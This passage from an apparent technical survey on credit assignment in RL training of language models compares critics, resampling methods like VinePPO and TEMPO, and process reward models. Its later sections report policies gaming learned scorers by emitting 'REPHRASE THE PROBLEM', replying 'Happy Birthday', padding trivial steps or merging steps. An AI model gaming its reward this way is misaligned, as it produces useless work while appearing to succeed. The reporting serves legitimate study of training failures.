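This gives a λ of 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The GAE weights then sum to about 5% of the response's length, so the estimate uses TD errors from further ahead in long responses. But the last TD error of a long response has a weight of only about e⁻²⁰, or two in a billion, in the first token's advantage estimate. The estimates for early tokens therefore still depend almost entirely on the critic.

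*VAPO* used the same base model as the DAPO experiment and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per question. Removing one component at a time gave these results:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| DAPO, which has no critic | 50 |
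| VAPO without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The three largest drops in score each came from removing a change to how the critic learns or how the policy uses it. A badly trained critic was far worse than no critic. The full method reached DAPO's score in 60% as many updates. Three repeated runs all peaked at a score of 60 or 61.

*VAPO*'s ten-point lead over DAPO is weaker evidence for critics in general, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct responses and DAPO does not. Without this imitation term, the lead shrinks to four points on a test of 30 questions.

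### A critic that only supplies the baseline

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got PPO to work on long reasoning with a much simpler setup. They trained Qwen2.5 models with λ = γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The critic was a separate copy of the base model with a randomly initialized output layer and no value pretraining. Its learning rate was five times the policy's, and it took 12 update steps for each policy step. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model from the same base, with about a tenth of the training steps.

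When Hu and colleagues compared λ values, 1.0 gave a fast, stable rise in reward, while 0.95 gave a slower, fluctuating rise and unstable response lengths. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. Much of the difference is probably due to the critics, since Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on many responses before they used it to train the policy. Hu and colleagues also averaged each policy update over 8,192 responses, which reduces the effect of the extra noise at λ = 1. These explanations are guesses, because no one has run the two set-ups side by side.

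Because λ was 1, the critic in Open-Reasoner-Zero supplied only a baseline, but a baseline that changes from token to token can still help assign credit. The later conference version of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that the critic gave lower values to repetitive text. Suppose a response falls into a loop and ends with a wrong answer. If the critic's prediction drops to 0 once the loop is under way, the tokens after that point get almost no blame, and the tokens that led into the loop get most of it. GRPO would penalize every token in the response equally, including thousands of repeated ones.

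### How accurate learned critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues directly tested whether a critic can tell a good step from a bad one, which final scores don't show. They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters with PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. To find the true value of a partial solution, they sampled 256 continuations from it and took the share that ended in a right answer. They compared the critic's predictions with these values.

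For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. It sometimes made large mistakes, rating nearly hopeless prefixes high and promising ones low. Its error also grew as solutions went on. The researchers suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for memorization to work, while later steps are too varied.

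They also sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training. Their method, which estimates values from a few sampled continuations instead of a critic, picked the best step far more often.

*Explained variance*, the usual check on a critic, did not reveal this problem. It is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's squared error to the variance of the true values, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally count as good.

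The two results are compatible because the measures compare different things. Much of the variation in value can come from the questions, since some are easy and others nearly impossible. If differences between questions made up 80% of the variance, a critic that predicted each question's success rate and ignored the solution would have an explained variance of 0.8, but it would give all five next steps the same prediction. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so the differences a critic has to detect are small.

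This helps explain why λ = 1 worked best in their own PPO runs. A critic that can estimate a question's difficulty makes a good baseline, but TD errors depend on differences in value between neighboring prefixes, and this critic was weakest at predicting those differences. The test did not cover value pretraining or responses of 10,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well the critics in VC-PPO and VAPO rank steps. Those methods improved final scores, but neither paper checked its critic's predictions against sampled continuations. Until someone does, Zhang therefore classes a critic's output as a predictive proxy, not a measurement of causal credit.

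### Newer critics and replacements

Critic-free methods are still widely used in 2026, but several projects have returned to learned value functions. *S3AC* (2026) combines value pretraining with token-level GAE and also uses the critic to help select training data. The MiniCPM RL Team's JustRL II recipe keeps GRPO's groups and adds a learned value function for very long reasoning in small models. The team attributes instability late in such training partly to the coarse group baseline and partly to wrong labels and badly matched problems. The recipe addresses both, so its success alone would not show how much the critic contributed.

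Other work changes the critic. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains it by classification instead of squared-error regression and leaves the policy's objective unchanged. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes generative critics, which generate text when estimating a value. *Le Critique* studies privileged critics, which can use information the policy doesn't have. A reference answer would be a natural choice, since it is available during training and doesn't depend on what the policy writes, so a baseline that uses it remains unbiased.

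Papers disagree on how much the update should rely on the critic's predictions. *Le Critique* advises against low λ in language model training because of the bias it introduces. *Trust the Critic More* uses λ = 0, which for some problems removes the update's dependence on the final reward.

Critics can also fail when the policy doesn't generate tokens strictly one after another. *LightningRL* (2026) trains diffusion language models, which fill in a block of tokens at a time. Adding a critic with GAE clearly lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics. The paper conjectures that the large changes between steps made the critic's predictions unreliable and often flipped the sign of the advantage, but it leaves measuring this to future work.

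Some methods try to estimate token-level values without a separate critic. *VIMPO* (Song and Zhao, 2026) derives a value function from the policy itself, using the conditions that an optimal policy must satisfy when training also penalizes distance from a reference model. Song and Zhao report better results than GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, with the largest gains on competition problems. *OPPO* (2026) instead uses a Bayesian recursion to estimate how the value changes from token to token. Both methods save the memory a critic would need, but errors in the values they infer still lead to errors in credit.

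### When a critic is worth its cost

The most visible drawback of a critic is the memory it needs. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate 112 GB for a critic with 7 billion parameters, including the optimizer's data, which roughly doubles what PPO needs for training. The critic also has to process every episode twice, once to make predictions and again to learn from the result. Pretraining length, learning rate and λ also have to be tuned for each model. The collapse from 60 to 11 without value pretraining shows how much damage a mistake can do.

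A critic can be smaller than the policy. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) used two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each to train a policy of 14 billion. Compared with a full-sized critic, the two small ones cut peak memory by 20% and saved about 20 seconds per training step, and the paper reports better results. At Kazemnejad and colleagues' rate of 16 bytes per parameter, the two small critics would take about 54 GB and a full-sized one 224 GB.

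Despite these drawbacks, a critic can reduce the sampling needed, because it provides a baseline without a group of responses to the same prompt. This matters most when each episode takes a long time, as with agents that spend an hour in a software repository. In mathematics, where responses take less time to generate, *VAPO* scored five points higher with 16 responses for each of 512 prompts than with one response for each of 8,192, even though it had a critic.

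A long training run also leaves more time to benefit from the upfront work of training a critic, especially if the tasks are similar enough for the critic to generalize between them. In a short run on responses of a few hundred tokens, GRPO with the corrections from DAPO or Dr. GRPO is the safer choice.

Developers who already sample groups of responses can do a rough check before committing to a critic. At several prefixes of each response, they can compare the critic's squared error in predicting the final reward with that of the group's average reward, excluding that response. If the critic's error is not clearly smaller, the critic adds little as a baseline and there is no case for lowering λ. If its error is clearly smaller, the critic is useful at λ = 1, but a lower λ also requires it to rank alternative steps from the same prefix. Testing this ranking requires sampling continuations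 from at least a small set of prefixes.

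## Estimating the value of a partial answer by resampling

A trainer can also measure a prefix's value directly, without a critic. It stops at the prefix, lets the policy write K separate continuations, grades them and averages the rewards:

V̂(s) = (1/K) · Σₖ Rₖ

Kazemnejad and colleagues built VinePPO on this estimate. It keeps the rest of PPO but replaces the critic's predictions with averages over K = 9 continuations. A step's credit is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets that credit. For the last step, the actual reward replaces the estimate after the step.

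In the running example, suppose five of nine continuations from the start succeed and six of nine succeed after the good search. The search's estimated advantage is 6/9 − 5/9 = +0.11, while its true advantage is +0.17. If four had succeeded after the search instead of six, the estimate would have been −0.11. The estimate is noisy, but the trainer draws new continuations each time, so the errors average out, unlike a critic's.

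Each estimate serves as the end value of one step and the starting value of the next, so an error in it pushes the two steps' credits in opposite directions. Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example in which the model writes (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. VinePPO assigned one line of algebra a credit of −0.3 and the next +0.4, although neither contains a mistake or an insight. Sampling noise alone could produce these two values.

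### Where VinePPO branches and what it gained

VinePPO branches at the boundaries between reasoning steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each line is a step. On MATH, it splits solutions at line breaks and punctuation outside formulas, and also splits steps longer than 100 characters at equals signs.

Many steps get zero credit, and VinePPO leaves them out of the update. In one eight-step solution to a problem about a parabola, the two steps that complete the square got +0.2 and +0.5, and the other six got 0.

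VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on the harder MATH problems. Every method trained on 64 episodes per question, but this count leaves out VinePPO's extra continuations. Training times on the same hardware give a fairer comparison with PPO:

| Model, trained on MATH | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best score | Reduction in time |
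|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9× | 3.0× |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8× | 1.5× |

The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller model, taking one-ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, would make training 1.9 times faster, not the reported 3.0 times, and the paper does not explain the difference. VinePPO was faster than PPO by either figure.

### How many continuations a step needs

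The average of K pass-or-fail continuations from a prefix with value p has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. For the good search, the values before and after are 1/2 and 2/3, so with nine continuations from each state the difference has a standard error of

√( (1/4 + 2/9) / 9 ) ≈ 0.23

This is larger than the effect of 0.17. The good search would get negative credit 17% of the time and exactly zero another 15%. It takes about 68 continuations from each state to make the effect twice its standard error. For a step with a smaller advantage Δ and a value near 1/2, it takes about 2/Δ² continuations from each state, which is 800 for an advantage of five percentage points and 20,000 for one point.

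VinePPO can work with nine continuations per prefix because each update averages over hundreds of episodes, so no single credit has to be precise. Many prefixes also have a value p near 0 or 1, which makes p(1 − p) small. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, 70% to 90% of VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value. An average of nine continuations cannot be that close to a value of 1/2, since the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. The high share of accurate estimates therefore suggests that most prefixes had values near 0 or 1.

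Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained the smaller model with one, three and nine continuations. Accuracy rose with the number of continuations, and the model learned fastest with nine, even when measured in hours of training.

### Branching where the policy is uncertain

The compute needed for resampling depends on how many points continuations are sampled from, so it helps to choose points where the value is likely to change. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu et al., 2025) chooses them using *cut points*, the tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9 when it sampled them. Between cut points, every token had a probability of at least 0.9, so the value hardly changes and sampling continuations from both ends would mostly waste compute. In one of the paper's examples, the model multiplies the price of a maple tree by 600, the number of pines, instead of by 24, and the digit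 6 is a cut point.

Their method for short responses, SPO-chain, ends a segment after every five cut points and samples nine continuations at each boundary. The segment's credit is the change in estimated value, and the update applies it only to the cut points. Guo and colleagues tested both parts on GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B:

| Training method | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 |
| GRPO, updating only cut points | 53.6 |
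| SPO-chain, updating all tokens | 55.0 |
| SPO-chain | 56.7 |

Restricting GRPO's update to cut points closed 7.9 points of the 11-point gap between GRPO and SPO-chain, with no extra sampling. Resampling added only about three more points, so better value estimates account for only part of the gain.

Shortening segments from five cut points to two improved results only slightly, while lengthening them to 100 made results much worse. SPO-chain also beat VinePPO on GSM8K and took less time to generate text because it branched at fewer places.

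### Trees that reuse their samples

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard the continuations after averaging their rewards. SPO-tree, Guo and colleagues' method for longer responses, also trains on them. For MATH, it samples six openings of 600 tokens, extends each in six ways by another 600 tokens, and completes each of those in six ways, giving 216 responses. The value of a segment's end is the average reward of the responses that continue from it, and the segment's credit is that value minus the average for its siblings, the segments that start from the same prefix.

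If all three levels were equally long, generating the 216 responses would take as many tokens as generating 86 responses independently. To keep one question from dominating a batch, SPO-tree spreads the responses over eight training iterations, so some updates use samples from an older policy.

Guo and colleagues compared SPO-tree with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained with a context limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000, and tested on 500 MATH problems:

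| Context limit in the test | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | SPO-tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

With a limit of 32,000 tokens, SPO-tree's lead shrinks to four problems out of 500. SPO-tree seems mainly to have taught the model to reach the same answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but isn't the same as solving harder problems. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, because the GRPO run updated every token while SPO-tree updated only cut points.

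### TEMPO: a tree from ordinary samples

A group of GRPO responses already forms a tree if some of them begin with the same tokens. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use this tree in a method called TEMPO, which needs no extra continuations. The value of a prefix is the average reward of the responses that share it, and TEMPO adds the change in this value to GRPO's credit:

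cₜ = [ R − mean(R) + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) ] / std(R)

Suppose the three good searches in the running example use exactly the same words. Treating each action as one unit gives these credits:

| Episode | Action | True advantage | Change in tree value | TEMPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good search | +1/6 | +1/6 | +1.33 |
| A | Redundant search | 0 | +1/3 | +1.67 |
| A | Right answer | +1/3 | 0 | +1.00 |
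| B | Good search | +1/6 | +1/6 | +1.33 |
| B | Right answer | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1.67 |
| C | Good search | +1/6 | +1/6 | −0.67 |
| C | Misreading and wrong answer | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2.33 |
| D | Bad search | −1/2 | −1/2 | −2.00 |
| D | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

Seven of the nine advantages computed from the tree are correct, partly because four rewards happen to match the true probabilities. TEMPO now gives the misreading in C a lower advantage than the search before it, which GRPO could not do. But only episode A contains the redundant search, so the estimated value after it is A's reward. The redundant search therefore gets the credit for the right answer and has the largest advantage in the episode. In other groups a wrong answer will follow such a search, so the error averages out, as it does under GRPO.

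*LEAF* (2026), a later method of the same kind, does not give a separate value to a prefix that occurs in only one response, so the redundant search and the answer in A would receive the same credit.

Long responses rarely share much text, so most tokens get the same credit as under GRPO. Tran and colleagues used groups of seven responses and studied trees with 7 to 11 branches. With 7 branches, TEMPO behaved much like GRPO. The model improved faster on questions with more branches, but it may also find those questions easier, so this is weak evidence for the method.

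Qwen3-4B trained with TEMPO scored 91.0% on MATH and 79.2% on medical exam questions, compared with 87.6% and 76.1% with GRPO. TEMPO reached GRPO's best scores 1.4 and 1.6 times faster, respectively. The size of the gain is uncertain. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH, TEMPO leads by 4.6 points in the main comparison but by only 0.5 to 2 points in a test with different group sizes. TEMPO's formula also gives extra weight to the tokens where responses diverge, which may account for some of the gain.

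### The same budget spent on whole episodes

TEMPO needs no extra sampling, but VinePPO needs a lot. MATH solutions have about eight steps, and sampling nine continuations from each of the seven boundaries between steps takes about as many tokens as 32 full responses, which GRPO could use for 32 more episodes.

In the running example, GRPO's average credit for a good search is less noisy than the credit from resampling, for the same number of attempts. Sampling nine continuations from just before the search and nine from just after it takes 19 attempts, counting the original episode and treating each continuation as a full attempt. The resulting credit has a standard error of 0.23. If GRPO used 19 whole episodes, about 14 would begin with a good search, and their average credit, before division by the standard deviation, would have a standard error of about 0.07.

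Whole episodes do so well here because the same search keeps recurring, whereas long prefixes almost never repeat. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) shows through a variance analysis that sampling more continuations from a prefix reduces the noise in its estimated value, while sampling more independent responses can't reduce that noise below a certain level. This result for the credit of a single prefix doesn't settle which use of the budget gives the better overall update, because an update also pools evidence from similar prefixes.

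The experimental results are mixed. *TreeAdv* (2026) fixed the number of responses per question at 16 and grew them from one, two or four trees. An instruction-tuned model learned best with one tree, while a base model learned best with four. Using four trees gave more independent starts but used the most tokens. A developer could also use the computing budget for more questions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 responses per question on GSM8K, and the larger groups produced more learning per question but not per unit of computation.

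VinePPO's advantage over PPO in training time has been measured only for responses of at most 1,024 tokens. It is conjecture that VinePPO would also beat GRPO with the same number of sampled tokens, or that either advantage would extend to responses of 10,000 tokens or more. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), generation already takes roughly 70% to over 90% of the time in a training step, so extra continuations would lengthen training on long responses almost in proportion to the number of tokens they add.

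### Why agents are harder to branch

To branch from a piece of text, the trainer only has to feed the prefix back into the model, which adds a little noise. An agent's prefix records what the agent did and saw, but the files, web pages and databases it changed exist outside the text. Zhang therefore treats restoring the environment as a separate operation from re-feeding the prefix. If the trainer doesn't restore the environment, continuations from the same prefix may start in different situations, in which case their average reward no longer estimates the value of the original situation.

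*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents to use graphical interfaces, saves the agent's whole container, including running processes and the browser's memory. Restoring the container closes network connections, and the paper warns that its checks cannot prove that the copy is fully equivalent, especially when outside services are involved. Restoring also cannot undo actions that have already taken effect outside the container, such as sending an email.

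*DeltaBox* (2026) saves the state while the agent waits for the model's next response, so the agent loses almost no time. It can also start several copies from any point in an episode. Running the continuations still takes a lot of compute. For an agent that takes 64 turns, nine continuations after every turn but the last would take about as much compute as 280 full episodes. *ProAct* (2026), which trains agents to play games, measured 3 to 6 seconds per step with a 4-billion-parameter model and judged such sampling too slow. It uses random moves for the continuations instead, which allows over 1,000 games of the puzzle 2048 in under three seconds. But random games measure how good a position is for a random player, and the policy may be able to win from positions where random play fails.

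Trees also save agents tokens and tool calls. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each node is one complete turn with its tool output, so branches share the earlier tool calls as well as the text. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the full tree method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) used 16% fewer tokens than GRPO. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model to predict the chance of success from each prefix and uses the predictions only to decide where to sample more. A bad prediction wastes compute but, unlike a critic's error, does not enter the credit directly.

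### When to resample

Resampling is most attractive when responses are short, a program can check the answer and good training problems are scarce. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so the model generalized better from the problems it learned to solve. Resampling is also reasonable for search agents with a fixed document collection, because their tools change nothing that the trainer would have to restore.

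Resampling, like GRPO, works only if the policy already succeeds fairly often. At a success rate of 1%, nine continuations all fail 91% of the time, so most steps get no credit.

For developers who already use GRPO, restricting the update to uncertain tokens or building a prefix tree from existing samples is a good first step, since neither requires more generation. If they then add continuations, sampling them from a few boundaries in each response is a better start than sampling them from every line. The fair baseline is a GRPO run that uses the same number of generated tokens for additional episodes instead of continuations.

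## Rewarding intermediate steps

Resampling needs new continuations at every update. A *process reward model* (PRM) avoids this by predicting each step's score instead of measuring it. The developer collects labels for individual steps, trains the PRM on them, and uses it to score each step of new responses.

Like a critic, a PRM produces a number at points inside a response. The trainer subtracts a critic's prediction as a baseline, and at λ = 1 the critic's errors cancel on average. But it adds a PRM's scores to the reward, so errors in them change what the policy learns, and collecting more episodes doesn't correct this.

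### Where step labels come from

PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, contains human annotators' judgments of whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on these judgments by giving a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model a new output layer and teaching it to classify steps as right or wrong.

Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, generated them automatically. It sampled continuations from each step and labeled the step by how often they reached the right answer. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimate that this takes about ten times as many samples as scoring whole responses.

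Labels from continuations measure how well the policy finishes from a step, not whether the step is correct. A step can contain an error that the policy usually repairs, or be correct but lead into a calculation that the policy usually gets wrong. This may be one reason Math-Shepherd's PRM scored only 31.5 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, while a PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The two PRMs also started from different base models. Cheng and colleagues' PRM averaged 57.5, but scored 69 on grade-school problems and only 46 on one set of olympiad-level problems.

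Some tasks, such as coding, allow a more direct check of each step. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes PRLCoder, which compiles and tests code to label each line as correct or incorrect.

### Step scores from log-probability ratios

A PRM can also learn from final rewards alone. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls such models implicit, because nobody labels the steps. PRIME, Cui and colleagues' training method, uses a second language model, π_φ, which starts as a copy of the policy. The score of token yₜ is

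r(yₜ) = β · log [ π_φ(yₜ | prefix) / π_ref(yₜ | prefix) ]

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant, 0.05 in their runs. A token scores above 0 if π_φ gives it a higher probability than π_ref does. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every token scores 0.

The token scores add up to a score for the whole response. After each batch, the trainer adjusts π_φ to raise this total for right answers and lower it for wrong ones. The loss doesn't depend on how the total is divided among the tokens. Training can produce a sensible division only by drawing on many responses, since raising the scores of tokens that appear mostly in right answers helps to fit many labels at once. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), an earlier paper on this kind of model, found that adding step-level labels didn't improve results further.

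PRIME subtracts a baseline from the token scores, sums them from each token onward, and adds the result to the ordinary RLOO credit. After 240 training steps on mathematics and programming, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven tests, compared with 36.9% for RLOO with outcome rewards alone. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps and about half the time.

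Updating π_φ during the run was essential. Cui and colleagues also tried a PRM that they trained in advance on 500,000 extra responses and then froze. It was accurate at first but became steadily worse at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones as the policy changed. PRMs that kept being trained on the policy's new responses became more accurate.

### Correctness, promise and progress

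Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, ask what a step score should measure. It could be whether the step is correct, how promising the situation is after it, or how much progress the step made, meaning how far it raised the chance of success. Four actions from the running example show the difference:

| Episode | Action | Correct? | Promise (value after) | Progress (change in value) |
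|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Redundant search | Yes | 2/3 | 0 |
| C | Good search | Yes | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| C | Misreading and wrong answer | No | 0 | −2/3 |
| D | Wrong answer | No | 0 | 0 |

A's redundant search is a valid query and leaves the chance of success at 2/3, so it gets the same scores for correctness and promise as C's good search. Only their progress scores differ, because progress is the value after the step minus the value before it, which is the advantage.

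Correctness can also be too strict a standard for rewarding steps. Cui and colleagues point out that a wrong step sometimes helps by ruling out an approach.

When Setlur and colleagues added promise scores from a strong model to the reward, the policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one example, it was asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form. It rephrased the question, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. The strong model could solve the problem both before and after the rephrasing, so that step had high promise but made no progress.

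In theory, the two scores give the same average update here, since they differ only by the value before the step, which acts as a baseline. But training uses only a few samples. Each trivial step the policy tried was reinforced, and the policy did not return to better solutions.

### Whose progress to measure

Progress measured with the policy's own continuations is exactly the advantage. The policy gradient already weights each action by its advantage, so adding α times the advantage to the outcome reward only multiplies the average update by 1 + α, without changing its direction. VinePPO benefited from such estimates, but it used them to replace noisier ones.

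Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different policy, which they call the *prover*, μ. The credit for action a after prefix s is

Q(s, a) + α · A_μ(s, a)

where Q is the policy's own expected reward and A_μ is the prover's advantage. In the running example, a prover that always misreads the page would fail after both the good search and the bad one. A very capable prover would notice the wrong bridge, search again and succeed after both. Neither can tell the searches apart. A useful prover succeeds often after the good search and rarely after the bad one. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement grows with how much the prover's advantages vary across the policy's possible next steps, and shrinks when they conflict with the policy's own advantages.

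"Rewarding Progress" trained a model to predict the prover's progress and used it to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics. Test accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training matched the outcome-only accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations. The iteration count excludes the continuations needed to train the predictor. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both models, so a prover need not be stronger than the model it helps to train.

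### Why summed scores invite padding

Reinforcement learning code usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward. This is safe with progress scores, because the intermediate values cancel and a step that leaves the value unchanged adds nothing to the sum. Potential-based shaping, an older technique, relies on the same cancellation. Scores for correctness or promise don't cancel, so if every valid search earns 1, an agent that searches ten times has earned 10 before it answers.

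PURE, Cheng and colleagues' method, replaces the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. Suppose a PRM gives three steps these scores:

| Step | PRM score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Makes an error | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Finishes correctly from the wrong number | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

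Summing the step rewards gives credit for the restatement even though the solution fails. A second restatement would raise the total from 0.7 to 1.5, while the minimum would stay at −0.5. Using the minimum still leaves a shortcut, because a response that restates the problem and then stops has a minimum of +0.8.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training of the larger mathematics model collapsed at step 25. The policy learned to write about how to approach a problem without solving it, and by step 80 its average score had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The minimum kept training stable for much longer. These are the average scores on five tests, using the minimum wherever a PRM was involved:

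| Base model | Before training (%) | Answer checks only (%) | PRM only (%) | PRM, with answer checks on 10% of problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

The runs with a PRM also matched the accuracy of answer checks alone on one of the tests in about 30% as many training steps. But the five-point lead in the last row comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a 40-question test on which the combined method scored 82.5% and answer checks alone scored 60.0%. The lead averages 0.6 points on the other four tests. Each score also comes from a run's best checkpoint, which makes small differences less reliable.

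### How policies gamed the PRM

Every PRM-only run in Cheng and colleagues' experiments eventually went wrong, even with the minimum. In one, the PRM's scores rose sharply at step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its high score for a harmless opening could not take into account that nothing followed. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

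The baseline created another loophole. One version subtracted the average step score of the other responses from the score of every step, so a response with more steps had more subtracted in total. The policy stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps and put its whole solution into a single step. PRIME's baseline has the same form, with tokens in place of steps, so developers who use it should monitor response length.

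Answer checks can also reward bad responses. In a run with doubled process reward model (PRM) scores, the checker accepted some long, repetitive responses because their final answers were right. The PRM did not detect the repetition, which was absent from its training data, and training collapsed within five updates.

### DeepSeek's objections and the replies

DeepSeek left process reward models (PRMs) out of R1 because the policy can exploit them and retraining them takes additional resources. Cui and colleagues describe three obstacles to using PRMs and report that DeepSeek had come to similar conclusions. First, steps and their correctness are hard to define. Second, a PRM has to keep up with the changing policy, which normally requires new step labels. Third, the initial training of a PRM adds a resource-intensive stage.

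PRIME addresses each obstacle. It scores tokens, so steps don't need to be defined. Its reward model starts from the policy's initial weights and learns from the final rewards the run already collects. PURE's results, however, support DeepSeek's concern about exploitation, because assigning credit by the minimum step reward delayed it but only answer checks stopped it.

PRIME and PURE were both tested at a smaller scale than R1, on models of at most 7 billion parameters. An extended PRIME run lasted 3,200 updates and PURE's longest runs lasted 1,000, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These runs could have been too short to reveal exploitation that takes thousands of updates to develop.

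### Language models as step critics

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model as the process reward model (PRM), with no extra training. This judge has at least 70 billion parameters, while the policies have 1 to 7 billion. It is given the reference answer and lists the wrong steps in a response. Its prompt tells it not to mark a step wrong merely because it builds on an earlier mistake. The main experiments collect four such lists and combine them by vote.

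Each token then gets 2 points if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step. CAPO normalizes these scores by subtracting their average over all tokens in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. If each action in the running example counts as one token and the judge makes no mistakes, C's good search gets −0.69 and the misreading gets −1.47, whereas GRPO gave both −1. The redundant search in A still gets the same credit as the good search, because it contains no errors.

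When Xie and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write long strings of simple, correct steps and averaged 26% instead of 30% on three mathematics tests. Padding can therefore appear even when the scores are not summed.

With the smaller penalty, CAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics tests from 31.3% to 34.8%. GRPO left the average almost unchanged, at 31.2%. CAPO's lead could be smaller over a GRPO run that improved the model.

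A language model that judges its own work may overlook the kinds of error it tends to make. This is called *self-evaluation bias*. CAPO reduces the risk by using a separate, much larger judge and giving it the correct answer. But a Qwen model judged the Qwen policies and a Llama model judged the Llama policies, so each judge may still miss errors typical of its policy. Swapping the two judges would be a simple way to test this.

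### When step rewards are worth using

Step rewards are most attractive when something other than a learned model can check the steps, as a compiler and tests can for code. A policy can still exploit weak tests, but a confident tone or a harmless opening won't help it pass them.

Step rewards also help when reference answers are scarce. In PURE's combined runs, about 7,200 of the 8,000 problems had no reference answer. When every response to a very hard problem fails, step scores can still differ between the responses, whereas GRPO gets no signal from the group. If answers are easy to check and the policy already succeeds fairly often, outcome rewards are the safer default.

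Any run with a learned scorer should keep some answer checks in the reward and track accuracy separately from the scorer's scores. Zhang treats scores from PRMs and language-model judges, like a critic's predictions, as proxies until someone compares them with the results of continuing from a step or deliberately changing it. A developer can make that comparison on a small set of steps before training. It can be repeated during the run because PRIME's frozen PRM was highly accurate at first but lost that accuracy as the policy changed.

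## Comparing turns across sampled episodes

Intermediate steps are easier to check in agent tasks, because every turn before the last ends in a tool call whose result a program can inspect. A trainer can use these results and the final rewards of other episodes on the same task to compute a *turn-level advantage* without a critic. This advantage is a separate credit for each turn, which all the turn's tokens share.

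### A reward for each turn

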